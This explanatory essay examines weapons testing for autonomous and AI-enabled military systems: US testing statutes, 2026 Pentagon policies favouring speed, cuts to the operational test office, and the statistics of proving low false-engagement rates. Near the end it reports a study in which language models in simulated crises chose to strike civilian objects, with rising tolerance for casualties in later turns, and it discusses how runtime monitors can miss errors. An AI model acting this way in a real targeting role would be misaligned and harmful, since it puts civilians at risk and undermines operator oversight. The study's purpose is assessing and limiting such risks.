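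The commander subtracts 50 points for each hit on the brigade's troops, 2 for each hit on civilians and 0.2 for each drone used. Each hit on the enemy adds 1 point on a quiet deployment and 5 in a war. Waiting scores zero, so the commander fields the untested drone if its total is above zero.

| Situation | Enemy hits | Drones used | Own troops hit | Civilians hit | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
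| Quiet deployment | +70 | −20 | −100 | −16 | −66 | Demand the test |
| War | +350 | −20 | −100 | −16 | +214 | Waive it |
| War, with drones at 20 times the price | +350 | −400 | −100 | −16 | −166 | Demand the test |
| War, with civilians counted like soldiers | +350 | −20 | −100 | −400 | −170 | Demand the test |

The commander cares as much about the troops in wartime as on the quiet deployment. Only the value of hitting the enemy has risen, so the commander would now accept up to six hits on friendly troops per 100 attacks before demanding the test. An officer can therefore sincerely defend the test requirement for years and then ask for a waiver in the first month of a war.

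A rival can make early fielding the better choice even in peacetime. If a neighboring army already has such drones, and the brigade would lose 80 points by going a year without them, it does better to field them early and lose 66.

### The cost of delay in Pentagon policy

For much of 2026, the Pentagon's leaders told officials to worry about the risks of delay. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that he wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment presumably means AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. He also told commanders to manage adoption rates as "decisive variables".

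Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon measures success by how fast the military adopts AI instead of how well the AI works. Adoption could be a fair sign of reliability if soldiers were free to refuse a bad system, but it is a much weaker sign when they are under orders to adopt AI.

Hegseth has also listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks, and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf said that halving the operational test office "speaks for itself".

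Two later memos apply the same thinking to weapons that shoot down drones. The September version told reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk and criticized slow safety reviews, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. It kept testing in place, and its fastest route to software approval is for systems that testers have already validated. It also created a shared store of hazard assessments, which could save time without lowering standards. The November version told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. This puts the risk of refusing a request on record immediately, while the risk of approving one may not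 show up until something goes wrong.

These policies are fairly strong evidence against the simple premise that militaries want the reliability that tests demand. Soldiers may want reliable weapons as much as ever, but they don't control the waivers. The January strategy set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It seems the board could waive the testing clauses of Directive 3000.09, but not Section 4171 of Title 10, which is a statute.

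## Whether the law makes weapons testing hard to skip

The waiver board cannot set aside a statute. The premise that law and an independent office back testing therefore depends on which weapons the testing statutes cover and whether the office still has enough staff to apply them.

### An office the Pentagon resisted

Congress began with a 1971 law requiring the Pentagon to send it operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told each service to assign that testing to a field command independent of the developers and eventual users, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. These commands reported to their own service's chief of staff, so each service was still judging its own weapons. Within the Defense Secretary's office, testing came under the official for research and engineering, whose main job was to develop weapons.

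By the early 1980s many members of Congress thought this arrangement let bad weapons through. In an August letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) traces the operational test office to two scandals: the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which did badly in tests. Pentagon leaders opposed a new office, saying existing ones already did the work, but the Senate voted for it 91 to 5 in 1983. The Pentagon was slow to fill the post, and the first Director, a former test pilot named John Krings, took office only in 1985.

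This history supports the premise about law but raises doubts about the premise that militaries want what tests measure. Congress made independent testing a legal requirement because it didn't trust the military to test its own weapons honestly.

### What the statutes require

The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section (section 139) requires the President to choose the Director from civilian life and without regard to political party. The President can remove the Director at any time, and having to give both houses of Congress the reasons makes a removal embarrassing but not difficult.

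Section 4171, the statute on operational tests, also protects the tests from interested parties. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars the contractor's employees from helping conduct the tests, except in roles that the military plans to give them in combat. Congress must receive the Director's report exactly as the Defense Secretary received it; the Secretary may attach comments but can't edit it. Because the weapon program pays for the tests out of its own funds, cutting the operational test office's budget doesn't directly cancel any trials, but it does remove the people who approve the test plans and judge the results.

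Section 4171 sets no pass mark. Once Congress has the Director's report, the Pentagon may begin full production even if the report is highly critical. A neighboring provision of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* describes low-rate production as leading to full production after "successful completion of operational testing", but doesn't define success. The law requires the Pentagon to test the weapon and show Congress the results, but doesn't require the weapon to meet a limit such as one false engagement in 1,000 attacks.

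Section 4172 adds live-fire testing. Testers load a crewed vehicle or aircraft for combat, with fuel and explosives on board, and fire at it with the munitions it would probably face. They test a munition or missile by firing it at realistic targets to see whether it destroys them.

| | Operational tests (section 4171) | Live-fire tests (section 4172) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Major defense acquisition programs, designated major subprograms, and elements of the missile defense system | Major systems with features that protect their users in combat, and major munitions and missile programs |
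| Needed before full production | Completed field tests, and the Director's report in the hands of Congress | Completed survivability or lethality tests, and a report to Congress |
| What officials can waive | Some conflict-of-interest rules for advisers, but not the tests | Full-scale tests, if the Defense Secretary certifies that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |

After a live-fire waiver, the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* allows testers to fire at components and subassemblies instead and combine the results with computer modeling and combat data. The President may also suspend the live-fire law in time of war or mobilization. Section 4171, which covers operational tests, has no such wartime clause, so as the law is written, those tests are harder to waive than live-fire tests.

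A program counts as major if it costs enough, or if the Defense Secretary or the operational test office designates it as such, as the watchdog group POGO explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. In the Pentagon's 2020 acquisition rules, the cost threshold was $525 million for research and development or about $3.07 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. A weapon below that threshold may still go through its own service's tests, but section 4171 doesn't hold back its production.

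### Two weapons that testing changed

Ford Aerospace built the Sergeant York, a pair of radar-guided guns on a tank chassis, to protect armored units from planes and helicopters. Its computer sorted radar contacts and ranked them as targets for the crew, so it depended on automated target recognition much as a modern autonomous weapon does. The Army planned to buy 618 and started production before realistic trials had shown that the weapon worked.

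In those trials, held in the spring of 1985, crews used the guns to defend a mock armored force against attacking aircraft. The new operational test office concluded that the Sergeant York was better than the Army's older gun but had not protected the force adequately and had been out of order too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the program on August 27, 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. He judged that the improvement wasn't worth the remaining cost.

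No testing statute forced Weinberger to do this, because Congress did not pass what is now section 4171 until 1989. Newer Soviet helicopters could also fire missiles from beyond the gun's range, a problem no repair would have solved. But the Army had defended the Sergeant York for years, and the gun would have been much harder to cancel if only the Army had evaluated it. The case is fairly strong evidence that an independent tester can help stop a weapon, but weaker evidence about what the statutes do.

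The Army and James Burton, an Air Force colonel working in the Pentagon, fought over how to test the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry into battle. Early Bradleys had aluminum armor around a cabin full of soldiers, fuel and ammunition. Burton wanted testers to fire Soviet-type weapons at fully loaded Bradleys and record what would happen to the people inside. The Army preferred to start with components and with vehicles that carried no live ammunition, arguing that a vehicle that burns to the ground yields little data on how the fire began.

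That is a reasonable point about engineering, but it also spared the Army embarrassing pictures. Burton accused the Army of arranging early tests to avoid fires, for example by filling fuel tanks with water. His superiors tried to transfer him to Alaska, and the dispute reached Congress, which passed the live-fire law in November 1986. The law settled their disagreement by requiring testers to shoot at vehicles loaded for combat. Tests on loaded Bradleys followed, and from 1988 the Army built them with heavier armor and liners to catch fragments inside the hull.

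The Army had as much reason as any military to want the results of a realistic test of the Bradley, because its own soldiers would ride in it. It still resisted the test, with thousands of vehicles on order, and Congress had to require it.

### How the F-35 got around the calendar

The F-35 program technically complied with section 4171, but the section did little to hold back production. The United States and its allies bought the aircraft in yearly batches of "low-rate" production while testing continued. The Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015 and flew its first F-35 strike, in Afghanistan, in September 2018. Formal initial operational testing began that December.

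The testing took almost five years. Open-air ranges couldn't reproduce dense modern air defenses, so the testers needed a simulator, which arrived years late. Section 4171 allowed them to use it because they combined it with real flights. Pilots finished the last simulated missions in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had delivered more than 990 aircraft.

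"Low-rate" production was already close to the full rate. Lockheed delivered 141 aircraft in 2022, and the planned full rate was about 156 a year. Withholding the full-rate decision therefore had little effect on the program, whereas a failed test would have left the Pentagon to decide what to do with hundreds of aircraft already in service. The tests were still useful, because engineers could work through the deficiencies they found, and the operational test office counted 873 unresolved ones in a report released in early 2020. But around the time of the approval, the office also found that the fleet was still less reliable than the services required, and the Pentagon went ahead anyway, as the statute allowed.

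Comparing the F-35 with the Sergeant York suggests that a test has the most influence before a weapon has many owners. The Army had received only a few dozen Sergeant Yorks when Weinberger cancelled the program. If a factory can make thousands of autonomous drones a month, even a short delay in testing could allow the whole purchase to be completed before the results arrive.

### Weapons that never reach the gate

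Weapons can fall outside section 4171 just because they are cheap. If a small attack drone cost $2,000, the Army could buy about 1.5 million of them before procurement spending passed the $3.07 billion threshold, provided that development spending stayed under its own limit. A threshold that high made sense when dangerous weapons were nearly always expensive, but a drone that chooses its own targets could do far more harm than its low price would suggest. The Director could still designate the drone program as major, though this would take time and attention from a small staff.

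A service can also choose a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which Congress created for fiscal 2016. The service either develops a usable prototype within five years or starts producing proven technology within six months, according to MITRE's *Middle Tier and Rapid Acquisition Pathways* (2018). The prototype must still work in a demonstration in an operational environment, but the law doesn't list middle-tier programs among those the operational test office must oversee.

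In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to watch more of these programs. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 by February 2026. Staff at the office told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) presents this as a concern about what might happen. It doesn't prove that any service has chosen the middle tier to avoid tests, since a service that wanted only speed would also choose it.

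Urgent-need purchases are faster still. MITRE lists a route for programs below the major-program threshold that aims to get equipment to troops within two years. Even for a major program, section 4171 doesn't prevent the military from fielding a weapon before the full-production decision.

Congress opened the widest route itself. Section 218 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025, creates an alternative test pathway and exempts programs on it from the initial operational testing in section 4171. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, applies to two groups:

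- any defense acquisition program that the Defense Secretary designates once the Pentagon has issued guidance on the pathway
- any new program "relating to software and covered hardware", which needs no designation

An autonomous weapon depends heavily on software, so a new one might well fall into the second group. If it didn't, the Secretary could put it in the first group. Section 218 sets no cost ceiling and doesn't require an emergency.

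A good argument for the pathway is that one big test at the end of development suits a tank better than a drone that gets new software every month. Section 218 replaces that single test with continuous testing. The service must combine developmental and operational testing in one strategy, collect raw data from prototypes and from weapons already in use, and keep the data where the operational test office can see it. For programs under its oversight, the office must evaluate the data throughout the weapon's life and identify risks. A well-staffed office might learn more this way than from a few weeks of trials.

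The Director can no longer insist on a particular test plan or approve the tests in advance, and the law doesn't tie any production decision to the results. In practice, a requirement to test before full production becomes a requirement to keep testing and let the Director observe. If the data showed a drone attacking buses, the Director could tell Congress, but production could continue while Congress considered how to respond.

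The exemption also weakens the argument that statutes protect tests from impatient officials. In January 2026, the waiver board couldn't have removed initial operational testing from a new drone program, but it may not have needed to, because Congress had already removed it in December 2025.

### Cuts to the operational test office

Hegseth's memo of May 27, 2025 left the testing statutes unchanged but cut the staff who apply them. It reduced the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It also ended contractor support within seven days, though leaders could request a review for particular contractors they thought necessary. Hegseth named Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, as acting head. The memo projected savings of more than $300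 million a year.

Breaking Defense reported that the memo told Quade to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions". That wording shows that the statutes had some effect, because Hegseth claimed to be cutting only what the law did not require. But the same analysts often do both the required and the optional work, so it is hard to cut the optional work without damaging the required work. Former defense officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but reduce independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

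Counts of the office's starting strength vary. The Washington Times (2025) gave 82 civilians and 12 people in uniform, while Warren's letter cites 126 authorized civilian positions. The audit's breakdown by department adds up to 89, and has the advantage of showing where the cuts fell:

| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
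| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The partial recovery was uneven. By January 2026, cyber assessment had nearly regained its old size, but the land warfare group, which would normally oversee a weapon like the Sergeant York, still had only about a quarter of its posts. GAO found that the office also shortened the list of programs it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years of never falling below 237. Even so, each civilian post now covers almost four programs, up from about three before the cuts.

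Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. A stoppage on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's test data, disrupted their access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of their secure rooms for classified work. They warned that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. Overworked staff have a reason to say this, and the audit credits the reorganization with streamlining some processes. But losing data access and secure rooms would have hampered even efficient staff.

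The memo also removed all but one of the office's posts in the Senior Executive Service, the civilian equivalent of generals and admirals. According to the audit passages in the letter from Senator Warren's office, officials at that level had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs and had kept the work going when administrations changed. Mid-level analysts will find it harder than senior officials did to tell a general that a favored weapon has failed.

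By July 31, 2026, the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, so the public could no longer read the results there. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, another Democrat, were demanding an explanation. Section 139 requires an unclassified version of any report that the Director classifies or restricts, but that version goes to Congress. The Pentagon might therefore be able to satisfy the statute without showing the results to voters and reporters. In the Sergeant York and Bradley disputes, much of the pressure on the Army came from the fact that the disputes were public.

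Scanlon reports that in November 2025 Hegseth defended taking more risk in procurement, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Early fielding can make troops safer, but the office's job is to find out when it does. A flaw that testers miss becomes an operational risk on the battlefield.

### What Congress has done about it

Congress first responded in December 2025 with a funding requirement that sets no amount. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Defense Secretary to request sufficient money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, and also to provide for support from federally funded research centers. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) came out in April, and the Arms Control Association reports that the request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. Either the Pentagon believes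 that about a third of the earlier funding is sufficient, or it did not take the duty very seriously. It is hard to prove which, because the law does not define "sufficient" as an amount. Warren and Norcross contend that the Pentagon isn't meeting the requirement.

The requested cut would take effect only if Congress agrees to it, and Congress has not settled the 2027 defense budget. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal from early December, would extend stopgap funding to March 19, 2027. Stopgap laws normally continue funding at roughly the previous year's rate, so the office would probably avoid the deepest cut until spring. An earlier stopgap also helped the office by pausing layoffs across the government in November 2025, after the office had sent out six rounds of layoff notices.

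Section 212 of the House committee's defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), deals with the office more directly. It would give the Director "a sufficient number of Deputy Directors", all from the Senior Executive Service. This would reverse the loss of rank but do less about the loss of staff, because the deputies would still need analysts to supervise. The text again leaves "sufficient" undefined.

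The later text, printed on December 8 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps section 212 and adds "availability of annual reports" to its heading. The committee's version did not mention the reports, which were still online when the committee finished in June. The phrase was probably added because the reports were later taken offline.

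Section 218 of the same print concerns the alternative test pathway and shares its title with a section of the Senate committee's bill. The wording in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would limit the automatic exemption for new programs to those on the formal software acquisition pathway. Programs "relating to software and covered hardware" would no longer qualify on that ground alone, so a drone maker could not avoid initial operational testing just because its drone runs on software.

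The Senate's change would narrow the exemption, but a service that wanted it could try to run its drone program on the software pathway. The change would also leave the Defense Secretary free to designate any other program. To make the tests hard to skip, Congress would need to limit the Secretary's power to designate programs, or require the Director's report before large purchases even on the alternative pathway. Neither the Senate's wording nor the House committee's section on deputy directors does either.

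The statutes on operational and live-fire testing have stayed in force over the past two years, and no official has claimed the power to ignore them. For a bomber or a warship, they still guarantee that an independent office will review the test results before full production, though that office has about half the civilian posts it had in May 2025. The premise that testing is hard to skip is much weaker for a cheap autonomous drone, which may cost too little to count as a major program. If it does count, its software may qualify it for the new exemption.

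## How much testing it takes to trust a targeting system

Section 4171 doesn't specify how many trials a weapon needs, and Directive 3000.09 requires only "sufficient confidence" that it will work. Statistically, about 3,000 trials without a false engagement would show that the small attack drone's false engagement rate is below 1 in 1,000. But this holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the attacks the drone will make in war, and getting a fair sample is much harder than running the trials.

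### Counting clean trials

Suppose the drone makes a false engagement with the same probability, p, each time it attacks, and a mistake in one attack doesn't make a mistake in the next any likelier. It gets through one attack without a mistake with probability 1 − p, and through n attacks with probability (1 − p)^n. If testers want confidence C that the true rate is below p, a drone whose rate is exactly p must have at most a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

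(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or −2.9957. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the bottom is ln(0.999), or −0.0010005, and the answer, rounded up, is 2,995 trials. When p is small, 3/p gives nearly the same result.

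If one false engagement occurs, the drone may still be good enough, but testers need more trials to show it. The chance of at most one false engagement in n trials is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), where p is the chance of one in each trial. When p is 1 in 1,000, this falls to 5% at about 4,740 trials. The last column below assumes that a test range can stage 20 attacks every day of the year.

| Limit on false engagements | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean trials |
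|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 299,600 | about 474,400 | 41 years |

The shortest test often fails good drones. A drone with a true mistake rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, would fail about a quarter of the time by making at least one mistake in 2,995 trials. A test that allowed one mistake in 4,740 trials would pass the same drone about 92% of the time, so a program manager who trusts the drone might well prefer the longer test.

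Testers have to choose the plan before they start. Suppose they planned on 2,995 clean trials, saw one failure and then decided to continue to 4,740. A drone exactly at the limit would have about a 7.6% chance of passing overall, instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that chance.

Even a test record with no errors leaves much doubt. If someone first considered every error rate equally likely and then saw 2,995 trials without an error, they would put the chance that the next 2,995 attacks would also be error-free at only about 50%.

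### Rates too low to test

Aviation requires failure rates so low that testing alone can't demonstrate them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

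The two NASA researchers also checked whether engineers could establish the required reliability by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly concluded that the dependability people require of the most critical software often lies near or beyond the state of the art.

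These results don't rule out testing for a limit of 1 false engagement in 1,000 attacks, which is far looser than the aviation standard. Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly, which seems to suit a drone. If a system makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate the aviation standard in 16 days. A drone's recognition software could likewise work through 30,000 recorded scenes in under an hour, but collecting 30,000 realistic scenes and establishing the right answer for each would take far longer.

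The looser limit is not enough when an army uses drones in large numbers. At 100,000 attacks a month, the army could expect about 100 false engagements. Cutting that to one would require a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean trials to prove. To show that a fleet of any size will average no more than one false engagement over a given period, testers need about three times as many clean trials as the fleet will make attacks in that period.

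### One lawful target in a hundred people

A classifier, a program that sorts what a sensor detects into categories, can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about half the people it flags. Suppose it scans 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are lawful targets, such as enemy soldiers. Its sensitivity, the share of lawful targets it flags, is 99%, so it flags 99 of them. Its specificity, the share of everyone else it correctly does not flag, is also 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 people, or another 99. Half of the 198 people flagged are therefore not lawful targets.

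The proportion depends heavily on who is in view, even though the classifier never changes:

| Lawful targets among the people in view | Share of flagged people who are not lawful targets |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

If testers put equal numbers of mock soldiers and mock civilians on the range, they would measure an error rate of 1% per attack, but the brigade would see 50% in the town. A limit on errors per attack therefore has to specify the mix of targets and bystanders in the trials. To meet the 1 in 1,000 limit in the town, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 bystanders. To show that it meets the limit, testers would have to run it on bystanders about 300,000 times without a mistake.

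A second sensor would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. If two such sensors were each 99% accurate and both flagged a person in the town, that person would be a lawful target 99% of the time. But if the same conditions cause errors in both sensors, the second flag adds little.

Software errors are often not independent, even when the programs are written separately. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran a million inputs through them. The versions made mistakes on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. An engineer who multiplies two small error rates to get a tiny one is usually assuming independence, which itself needs testing.

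### Trials that don't resemble the war

In 2021, the US Air Force gave an experimental target recognition program data from a sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. The program had learned from slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90% in the title was the program's own confidence in its answers, not a measured accuracy.

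Simpson gave no number of trials, and one experimental program is weak evidence of how accurate today's software is. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and the Pentagon has written rules for testing it. But militaries publish few accuracy figures for target recognition, and Military Times was still citing this one in 2026. The case is better evidence about testing, because the Air Force could have run thousands of successful trials with the first sensor and learned almost nothing about how the program would perform with the second. The program's confidence score gave no warning of the failure.

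More data would help, but the military often can't get it. A carmaker can photograph pedestrians from every angle, whereas an air force may have many overhead pictures of a Russian missile launcher and hardly any from the side. Developers supplement these with synthetic pictures made from real ones, so the trials may be based on the developers' guesses about what the launcher looks like.

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the drone does badly. Suppose that camouflage netting appears in 1% of trials, and the drone makes a false engagement in 5% of those and none of the others. Its overall rate is 1 in 2,000, well inside the limit. Once the enemy drapes netting over everything, including decoys and parked buses, the rate becomes 1 in 20. The trials measured both rates correctly, but the higher one doesn't show in the average.

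Software updates also weaken old results, since the 2,995 clean trials tested only the version that flew them. At 20 attacks a day, a full set takes 150 days. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy calls for putting the latest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, which is too soon to finish a new set of trials for each one at that pace. Most of those models will do office work or planning, but a similar schedule for weapon software would also leave too little time for a full set.

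Testers don't always have to start again when the software changes. They can run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 recorded scenes and examine only the scenes where the two disagree, a form of differential testing. This finds new mistakes with less work, but it misses mistakes that both versions make and those that appear only when the new software flies a real drone.

Swarms create a different counting problem, because identical drones tend to make the same mistakes. If testers launch 100 identical drones at each of 30 scenes, they record 3,000 attacks but in the worst case have only 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 10. The same correlation means that mistakes in combat tend to happen together. An average of one false engagement in 1,000 attacks could come from a swarm of 100 drones that makes no mistakes on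 99 launches and then sends ten drones into a bus station on the next.

Finally, the error rate depends on the operator as well as the software. If the software proposes a wrong target once in 100 attacks and the operator catches nine out of ten of those mistakes, the two together meet the 1 in 1,000 limit. If the operator is tired and catches only half, the rate rises to 1 in 200 with the same software. An operator may also choose not to use the software. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. A trial with rested volunteers who like the equipment would miss both problems.

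### Pentagon guidance on testing AI

The Pentagon's testers know about most of these problems. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Pentagon's operational test office issued in December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Developers may see one set of test data, but testers must withhold another that shares no examples with the training data. The withheld set must include examples unlike the training data, to show how the system performs when conditions change. If the Air Force had tested its missile program this way before relying on it, the testers would have had a good chance of catching the failure, provided they had thought to include pictures taken from above.

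The manual also requires live-fire testers to try to deceive the system and corrupt its data. Program managers must decide in advance which changes after fielding will require new tests, and testers must help detect when the data a system receives in service drifts from the data it was trained on. Testers must also check whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react to it.

Like Directive 3000.09, the manual sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials. Testing plans must include technical measures, such as accuracy and the share of real targets that the software finds. These are easy to compute, but CNAS (2025) warns that they may not reflect how well a system performs in operations. In the town, for example, a weapon with 99% accuracy was wrong half the time when it identified a target.

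The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labeled. It does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The manual says both will be added when test procedures mature. It suits a drone that recognizes vehicles from labeled pictures, but may not fully cover one that learned its attack maneuvers by reinforcement.

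The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September. The September guidebook lists difficulties such as requirements that are often vague, inconsistent or untestable, and AI components whose inner workings testers can't inspect, which leads to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It also notes that when nobody is steering, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

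The September guidebook is advice and leaves out decision aids that do not act physically, so neither it nor the 2024 manual covers a language model that recommends targets to an officer. The February guidebook is probably the closest fit.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by October 3. None seem to have been published by early December, though the memorandum allows for classified versions. It also called for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions" and robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. The zero-failure rule measures reliability, but no comparable formula exists for robustness because testers can't randomly sample conditions that nobody has foreseen.

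### Language models choosing targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports simulated crises in which language models made military decisions. Every model tested chose to strike civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Newer models have since replaced both, and commanding a simulated war is a very different task from that of a drone's seeker. The figures are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but they show that a fairly small experiment can expose a serious problem.

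Tests are much better at rejecting bad systems than at approving good ones. If a system made a mistake in one trial out of six, 17 trials would catch it at least once about 95% of the time. It takes 2,995 trials without a mistake to gain the same confidence that a system meets the 1 in 1,000 limit. A test requirement can therefore be useful early on by eliminating weapons that nobody should field, even if there are never enough trials to prove that the remaining weapons are safe.

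The simulations also suggest that p may not be constant. The models' average tolerance for civilian casualties, on the study's scale, rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones. Testers who ran only short scenarios would have measured the lower figure. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure probability changes during a mission, testers need to do even more testing, because they have to sample each stage separately.

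An Air Force exercise called DASH-2 tested AI on a more ordinary staff job, planning how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Human planners make mistakes too, so a fair test would score both. But even at one minute per plan, an officer would need ten minutes to check all ten AI plans, and in a hurry might check only the first.

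### Ways to need fewer live trials

Testers usually turn to simulation to limit the cost of live trials. GAO has urged the Pentagon to test in repeated rounds using digital twins, virtual copies of a weapon that engineers update to match the real one. A simulator can run a million attacks overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, and it is very good at finding failures, but it can't rule out failures that depend on something its programmers left out. Suppose that 1 real scene in 500 contains such a thing, and the drone makes a false engagement in half of those scenes. Its true rate of false engagements is then at least 1 in 1,000, however many simulated attacks it has completed without one. Only live trials can show how much the simulated and real rates differ, so the manual requires testers to validate their simulators.

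A runtime monitor is a separate, usually much simpler program that checks the weapon as it operates and stops it when something is wrong. The manual requires testers to support such safeguards for fielded systems, including automatic disengagement and a way to return to an earlier version. A monitor that blocks attacks outside a marked area has only a few rules, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a classifier. It can ensure that the drone won't attack the next village, within the accuracy of the drone's navigation.

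The monitor can't tell whether an object in the area that the drone has identified as a truck is actually a bus. A monitor could stop any attack in which the classifier's confidence fell below 80%, but the Air Force program of 2021 would have passed that check while being wrong three times out of four. A monitor with its own sensor would do better. But to prove a claim that it catches 90% of the drone's mistakes, its makers would need a large collection of those mistakes, which are hard to collect because a good drone makes very few.

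Narrow operating envelopes reduce the variety of conditions that testers must sample, and they can exclude places with many civilians. In a stretch of sea where half the vessels are enemy warships, the classifier from the town example would be wrong in only 1% of its attacks. Narrow envelopes also make errors easier for people to spot. Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, said that when uses are narrow, operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like.

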